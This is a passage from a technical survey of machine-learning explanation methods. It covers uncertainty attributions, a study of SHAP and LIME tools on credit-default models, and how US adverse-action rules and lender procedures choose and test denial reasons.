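where $s^2$ is the variance of the predictions and the covariance is taken over the networks $m$. In the linear example above, the covariance matrix has 1 in both diagonal entries and −0.9 in the other two, which adds up to 0.2. An analyst can keep only the diagonal, which gives 1 for each feature, or share the other entries equally between the features, which gives 0.1 each and matches the Shapley values.

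Bley and colleagues tested both versions by removing features in ranked order with conditional resampling and measuring the area under the curve of the remaining variance. They used the 100 most uncertain test records from each of seven regression datasets. The table shows average scores (lower is better). LRP stands for layerwise relevance propagation.

| Method | Ensemble of 10 networks | Monte Carlo dropout |
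|---|---|---|
| Covariance of LRP, diagonal only | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Covariance of LRP, shared | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP applied to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient of the variance | 0.482 | 0.510 |

The diagonal did best, although its values need not add up to the variance. Bley and colleagues suggest that the interactions between features become unreliable as the test replaces more features. The comparison has no random ranking, which matters because replacing any features with typical values would probably make the most uncertain records less uncertain.

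They also created a known cause of uncertainty by training networks on photographs of faces without eyeglasses. When the networks then classified people who wore eyeglasses, the explanations attributed much of the uncertainty to the eyeglasses. This share fell after further training on photographs of people wearing them. A second experiment with hats gave the same result.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, applied eight metrics to the diagonal version. Using Monte Carlo dropout on wine-quality data, they repeated each explanation with different random seeds. Feature rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of at least 0.96 for LRP and the gradient methods, but only 0.13 for LIME and 0.005 for sampled SHAP. Sampling error explains the difference. It varies between runs of the network, so it looks like disagreement between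 runs about the features.

The perturbation test hardly detected this problem. It again measured the area under the uncertainty curve, which was 1.12 for LRP and the gradient methods, 1.21 for LIME and 1.22 for SHAP. If the curve starts at 1, as the paper's discussion of relative changes implies, removing the supposed sources of uncertainty made the predictions more uncertain on average under every method. Schiller and colleagues acknowledge that replacing features can introduce new uncertainty.

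Another metric from Schiller and colleagues uses this effect deliberately. They move one feature to four standard deviations above its mean, which should make it a major source of uncertainty, and check whether its rank improves. On the wine data, the rank improved by about 70% for LRP and the gradient methods but worsened for SHAP and LIME. On handwritten digits, where they inverted small patches of the image instead, the ranks worsened for every method. They could not tell whether the attributions or the choice of perturbation caused this.

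## Credit models of four kinds

Lenders in the United States must give people the main reasons for turning them down, so an unfaithful explanation of a credit model can put a lender in breach of the law. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on four kinds of model they had trained on the same credit data. Stanford researchers and FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, ran the study jointly. Nobody knew the correct explanation for any applicant, so the researchers compared the features each tool named with features chosen at random and with closely correlated ones.

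### The data, models and tools

The data came from one of the three main US credit bureaus and covered people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The researchers trained the models on 312,715 records and kept 337,737 for testing. The models predict whether an applicant will fall badly behind on a credit card or go bankrupt within two years. About 15% of the applicants with a known outcome did.

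The two complex models use all 652 features, which include balances, late payments and recent credit inquiries. The two simple models use 44 that a selection procedure chose. Accuracy in the table is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Features | Structure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
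| Logistic regression | 44 | Weighted sum | 0.820 |
| Simple neural network | 44 | Two hidden layers, 8 units | 0.802 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 1,000 trees | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | Two hidden layers, 30 units | 0.860 |

The complex models differ from the simple ones in both structure and number of features, so the study's results cannot show which difference makes a model harder to explain.

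Five companies supplied reasons for denials, and Blattner and colleagues added four open-source tools. Six of these nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME. Four of the SHAP tools ranked features by signed value, so they named the features that most raised the predicted risk of default. The other two ranked by absolute value, so they could also name features that lowered it. Two of the three LIME tools also ranked by absolute value.

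Each tool named four features for each of 3,000 applicants. XGBoost had given all these applicants a default probability above 10%, the study's threshold for rejection. The researchers used the same applicants for every model, although another model might have approved some of them.

### Two tests for a rejected applicant

In the nearest-neighbour test, the researchers looked for another applicant with very similar values on the four named features and checked whether the model also rejected them. If the model approved the neighbour, something other than the four features must have mattered. Like AXE, described in the OpenXAI section, this test alters no inputs, but it can reward a feature that the model ignores if that feature closely tracks one the model uses.

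The perturbation test changes the four named features and measures the fall in the predicted probability of default. The researchers moved each numerical feature by one standard deviation in the direction that should lower the risk, while staying within the range in the data. A change this large can cross thresholds in a tree ensemble that small noise would not cross. The researchers also flipped every yes-or-no feature and replaced every category with another at random, even if this raised the risk. A second version, which left a feature alone when no favourable change was possible, gave similar results.

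The researchers repeated the perturbation test on four random features and on the four features most closely correlated with the named ones. The second comparison is stricter. If a tool names "late payments in the last 60 days" when the model mainly uses "late payments in the last 90 days", the named feature may still score higher than a random one, but it should score lower than the 90-day feature.

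### Results by model and tool

The table gives averages for each group of tools. The last column shows how often the named features lowered the predicted risk by more than their closest correlates did. The study does not separate XGBoost from the larger neural network in its average for the complex models, and it gives no fidelity figures for the simple neural network.

| Model | Tool | Neighbours approved (low is good) | Change in default probability | Applicants moved below the threshold | Beat correlated features |
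|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SHAP, signed | 9% | −0.07 | 9% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | SHAP, all six | 8% | −0.05 | 8% | 92% |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% | −0.12 | 16% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | Random features | 27% | +0.01 | 2% | |
| Complex models | SHAP, signed | 4% | −0.04 | 13% | 100% |
| Complex models | SHAP, all six | 9% | −0.03 | 11% | 96% |
| Complex models | LIME | 28% | +0.01 | 3% | 56% |
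| Complex models | Random features | 33% | 0.00 | 2% | |

The signed SHAP tools beat random features on both tests, for the logistic regression and the complex models. Blattner and colleagues conclude that good tools work on both simple and complex models, and that the choice of tool matters more on complex ones. On the nearest-neighbour test, the gap between SHAP and LIME was 10 percentage points on the logistic regression and 19 on the complex models.

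Some tools did no better than chance. On the complex models, LIME beat random features in 78% of the nearest-neighbour comparisons but only 56% of the perturbation comparisons. One of the SHAP tools that ranked by absolute value did worse than random features even on the simpler logistic regression, where changing the tool's four features raised the average default probability by 0.08.

Contrary to the general pattern, LIME's features lowered the logistic regression's predicted risk by more than signed SHAP's in the perturbation test (0.12 against 0.07). The design of the test probably explains this. Suppose an applicant is average on feature A, which adds 2 to the log-odds of default per standard deviation, and three standard deviations above average on feature B, which adds 1. LIME ranks A first because it measures sensitivity, while SHAP ranks B first because it measures the difference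 from the average applicant, which is 0 for A and 3 for B. Improving each feature by one standard deviation lowers the log-odds by 2 for A and 1 for B, which favours LIME. The nearest-neighbour test favours SHAP, because a neighbour with the same value of B also has log-odds raised by 3, while a neighbour with the same value of A is only average on that feature.

LIME's poor results on the complex models are also partly due to the use of absolute values. The published averages imply that about 19% of neighbours were approved for the two SHAP tools that used absolute values, compared with 4% for the four that used signed values. A long credit history may have a large effect on the prediction, but if it counted in the applicant's favour, it is not a reason for the denial, and other people who share it will often be approved. Most of the LIME tools also used absolute values, so comparing them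 with signed SHAP exaggerates the difference between the two methods.

Even the best tool moved only 15% of applicants below the threshold on the complex models, because many applicants were far above it and four features are a small part of a model with 652. For the same reason, the falls in probability are not directly comparable between models, a problem that also arises with AOPC scores for language models. The random features show how a poor explanation scores on each model, but the study does not estimate the best possible score.

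Four of the companies also built their own models from the same data. The perturbation test included five of these models, and changing the named features moved between 11% and 38% of applicants below the threshold, depending on the model.

### How correlated features blur the result

A model with hundreds of features often has several that record much the same fact. Suppose a simple model has one feature for late payments, which adds 1.5 to an applicant's log-odds of default, and another for high credit use, which adds 0.8. A complex model splits the first into payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, each of which adds 0.5. Late payments still add 1.5 in total, but high credit use ranks first in the complex model because it adds more than any single late-payment feature.

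Splitting the feature also weakens the perturbation test. Changing either the 30-day or the 60-day feature alone lowers the log-odds by 0.5, so a correct explanation scores no better than one that names a correlated feature. Changing all three features together lowers the log-odds by the full 1.5. The nearest-neighbour test is less affected, because someone who matches the applicant on one measure of late payments will usually be similar on the others. This helps to explain why the complex models rejected nearly all the neighbours, although changing the same four features rarely reversed a rejection.

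Tools also appear to disagree when they list different, correlated features that record the same fact. Blattner and colleagues counted how many of the four reasons two tools shared, first by exact feature and then by feature group. They grouped the features by kind of information (14 groups), by type of loan (4 groups), and by both together (56 groups).

| Tools compared | Model | Exact feature | 14 groups | 56 groups | 4 groups |
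|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, signed | Logistic regression | 2.38 | 2.71 | 2.60 | 3.17 |
| SHAP, signed | Complex models | 1.79 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 3.10 |
| LIME | Logistic regression | 1.14 | 2.64 | 2.44 | 3.60 |
| LIME | Complex models | 0.31 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.41 |

They write that much of the disagreement between good tools disappears after grouping. The figures for the complex models support this only for the coarsest groups. Two signed SHAP tools differ on an average of 2.21 reasons before grouping and 1.75 with 14 groups, a reduction of about a fifth. With four groups the average falls to 0.90, but "credit card" and "mortgage" are such broad categories that even unrelated lists would often overlap.

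The correlations between the features that different tools selected are better evidence. On the complex models, they averaged 0.45 for signed SHAP, 0.17 for random pairs of features and 0.13 for LIME. The signed SHAP tools therefore often selected related features, while the LIME tools did not.

The reasons also depended on the model. With signed SHAP, XGBoost shared 30% of its reasons with the larger neural network and 25% with the logistic regression. The models may have learned different patterns, so these differences are not necessarily a fault. The simple neural network's results are harder to explain. It used the same 44 features as the logistic regression, but the two shared only 7% of their reasons. Picking four features at random for each model would give about 9%.

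### The duty to give reasons in 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to state its "principal reasons", and a federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details. As Shanklin and colleagues explain, under the rule's official interpretation the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on an applicant's credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered it.

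Regulators discourage listing more than four reasons, or in some cases five, but they do not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. The official interpretation gives two example methods. A lender can name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who scored at or just above the passing mark or for all applicants. It can also use another method that produces substantially similar results.

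In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed that the duty applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. It also reminded lenders to check the accuracy of any method that only approximates their model. The bureau withdrew this guidance in 2025, but the law and the official interpretation stayed in force.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from July 21. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule removes the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule keeps the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected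 characteristic.

Congress wanted the notices to deter discrimination, since a lender that must explain its decisions cannot hide an unlawful reason as easily. The notices also help people correct errors in their records and learn how they could qualify in future. But the law does not require a lender to say what changes would lead to approval, and these can be very different from the reasons for the denial.

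Blattner and colleagues measured this difference by asking companies for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the companies proposed an average of 8 changes per applicant, which were enough for 80% of applicants. For XGBoost they proposed an average of 62, enough for 36%, and for the larger neural network 137, enough for 27%. For between 25% and 37% of applicants, depending on the model, the proposed changes shared no feature with the stated reasons.

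### How a Wells Fargo procedure chooses reasons

The Wells Fargo procedure, which the bank later applied to patent, chooses the reasons listed in a denial notice. It groups related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in log-odds among the factors. Each factor's share is its Shapley value, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

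Shanklin and colleagues show that this choice is equivalent to maximising a perturbation metric. Let $N$ be a notice that names $k$ of the $m$ factors. Draw a random group of factors $D$, replace their values with those of the reference profile, and record the fall in the log-odds $s$. The notice's score is the correlation between this fall and the share of its named factors that belong to $D$:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(N)=\mathrm{corr}_D\Big(s(x)-s(x_{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\Big)$$

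The probability of drawing $D$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}$$

so very small and very large groups are the most common. For notices of the same length, ranking by this correlation gives exactly the same order as ranking by the average Shapley value of the named factors. The procedure is therefore bound to do well on this metric, like the greedy tree rankings described earlier, so the useful question is whether the choices built into the metric suit a denial notice.

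#### The reference profile

Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference profile close to the approval threshold over the much stronger one in the Wells Fargo researchers' illustration. They argue that the law supports this choice, because the first example in the official interpretation uses applicants at or just above the passing mark. The procedure allows a profile close to the threshold.

The choice can change the main reason. Suppose each missing year of credit history adds 0.2 to the log-odds of default, and each extra ten percentage points of credit use adds 0.3. An applicant has 3 years of history and uses 90% of the available credit.

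| Reference profile | Share of short history | Share of high credit use | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold: 4 years, 50% | 0.2 | 1.2 | High credit use |
| Very strong: 15 years, 20% | 2.4 | 2.1 | Short history |

This applicant's history is almost typical of people who only just qualified. A notice that listed it first would distract from the credit use that kept the applicant from being approved.

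The legal argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because the official interpretation also allows a comparison with the average of all applicants. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) reports that some lenders instead compare applicants with the maximum possible score, which has the practical advantage of staying the same when they change their approval threshold.

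#### Factors that act together

The law gives less guidance on how to treat factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, giving history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries.

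Correcting either history or credit use would remove their whole joint effect of 4, which is more than correcting either of the factors named in the notice would achieve. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is not a complete answer either. In the same example, it would name history and credit use, although correcting the second achieves nothing once the applicant has corrected the first. Choosing the pair with the largest combined effect gives a third notice:

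| Rule for choosing two reasons | Reasons named | Fall in log-odds if both are corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 |
| Largest effects when corrected alone | History, credit use | 4 |
| Largest combined effect | Late payments, and either history or credit use | 7 |

Shanklin and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone then gives both a score of zero, even though together they caused the penalty.

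Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not settle whether to divide joint effects. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, which is reasonable if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility, but the law does not define the term this way. The aim of helping people find errors is a reason to name factors whose correction would make a large difference. A lender that uses Shapley values therefore cannot rely on the method's mathematical properties alone and has to justify dividing joint effects. They leave justifying the metric's other parts, including its use of a correlation, to future work.

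### Grouping and testing reasons in practice

FinRegLab wrote its 2026 framework after discussions with banks that use machine learning in lending. It advises against an early shortcut in which lenders trained a linear model to imitate their credit model and then explained the linear model instead. It also recommends choosing an explanation method that suits the model. Many lenders use interventional Tree SHAP for XGBoost and Integrated Gradients for neural networks.

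The framework gives an example of why lenders group features. One applicant's four largest Shapley values (0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15) all belong to measures of late card payments, so without grouping, the notice would list four versions of the same reason. Grouping combines them into a single late-payment reason with a value of 0.7, and the notice can then also list high credit use (0.2), high unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1).

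Adding up the Shapley values within each group can give different results from treating each group as a single factor from the start, as the Wells Fargo procedure does. Suppose two measures of late payments and one of credit use add 6 to the log-odds, but only when all three are unfavourable. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 2, so late payments get a total of 4 and credit use gets 2. If late payments are treated as a single factor, each reason gets 3. When groups interact, adding up the values can therefore favour a reason because the model has more features for it.

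FinRegLab warns that careless grouping can hide what the model is doing, and that correlation alone does not justify grouping two features. A group also has to be specific enough to satisfy the law. "Recent late payments" may be more useful than a list of three similar measures, but an applicant would learn very little from "credit problems".

To test the reasons, the framework adapts the perturbation test of Blattner and colleagues to groups of features:

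1. Take a denied applicant and one of the reasons in the notice.
2. Choose a random person from among the best applicants, and copy that person's values for every feature behind the reason.
3. Run the model again, and check that the predicted risk falls and that the reason moves down the ranking.
4. Repeat this with other strong applicants, and record the average improvement with a confidence interval.
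5. Do the same for reasons that the notice left out, and check that they improve the score by less.

Changing a whole group at once addresses the problem with the 30-, 60- and 90-day late payments, where changing one feature had little effect. Copying the group's values from a real person also keeps them consistent with one another, but they may still conflict with the rest of the record. For instance, if the lender put late payments and overdue balances in different groups, the altered applicant could have no late payments but a large overdue balance. FinRegLab acknowledges that related features can remain outside a group and that the test does not provide perfect ground truth.

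The last step is the most informative because it could show that the notice left out a more important reason. Checking that a reason moves down the ranking is a much weaker test, because a reason will usually lose most of its Shapley value once the applicant's record matches that of a strong applicant, whether or not it was originally ranked correctly.

Using the best applicants also brings back the problem of the reference profile. In the earlier example, copying the very strong profile's credit history lowers the log-odds by 2.4, while copying its credit use lowers them by 2.1, so the test would confirm short history as the main reason. With values from people who only just qualified, the log-odds would fall by 0.2 for credit history and 1.2 for credit use, and the same test would support high credit use.
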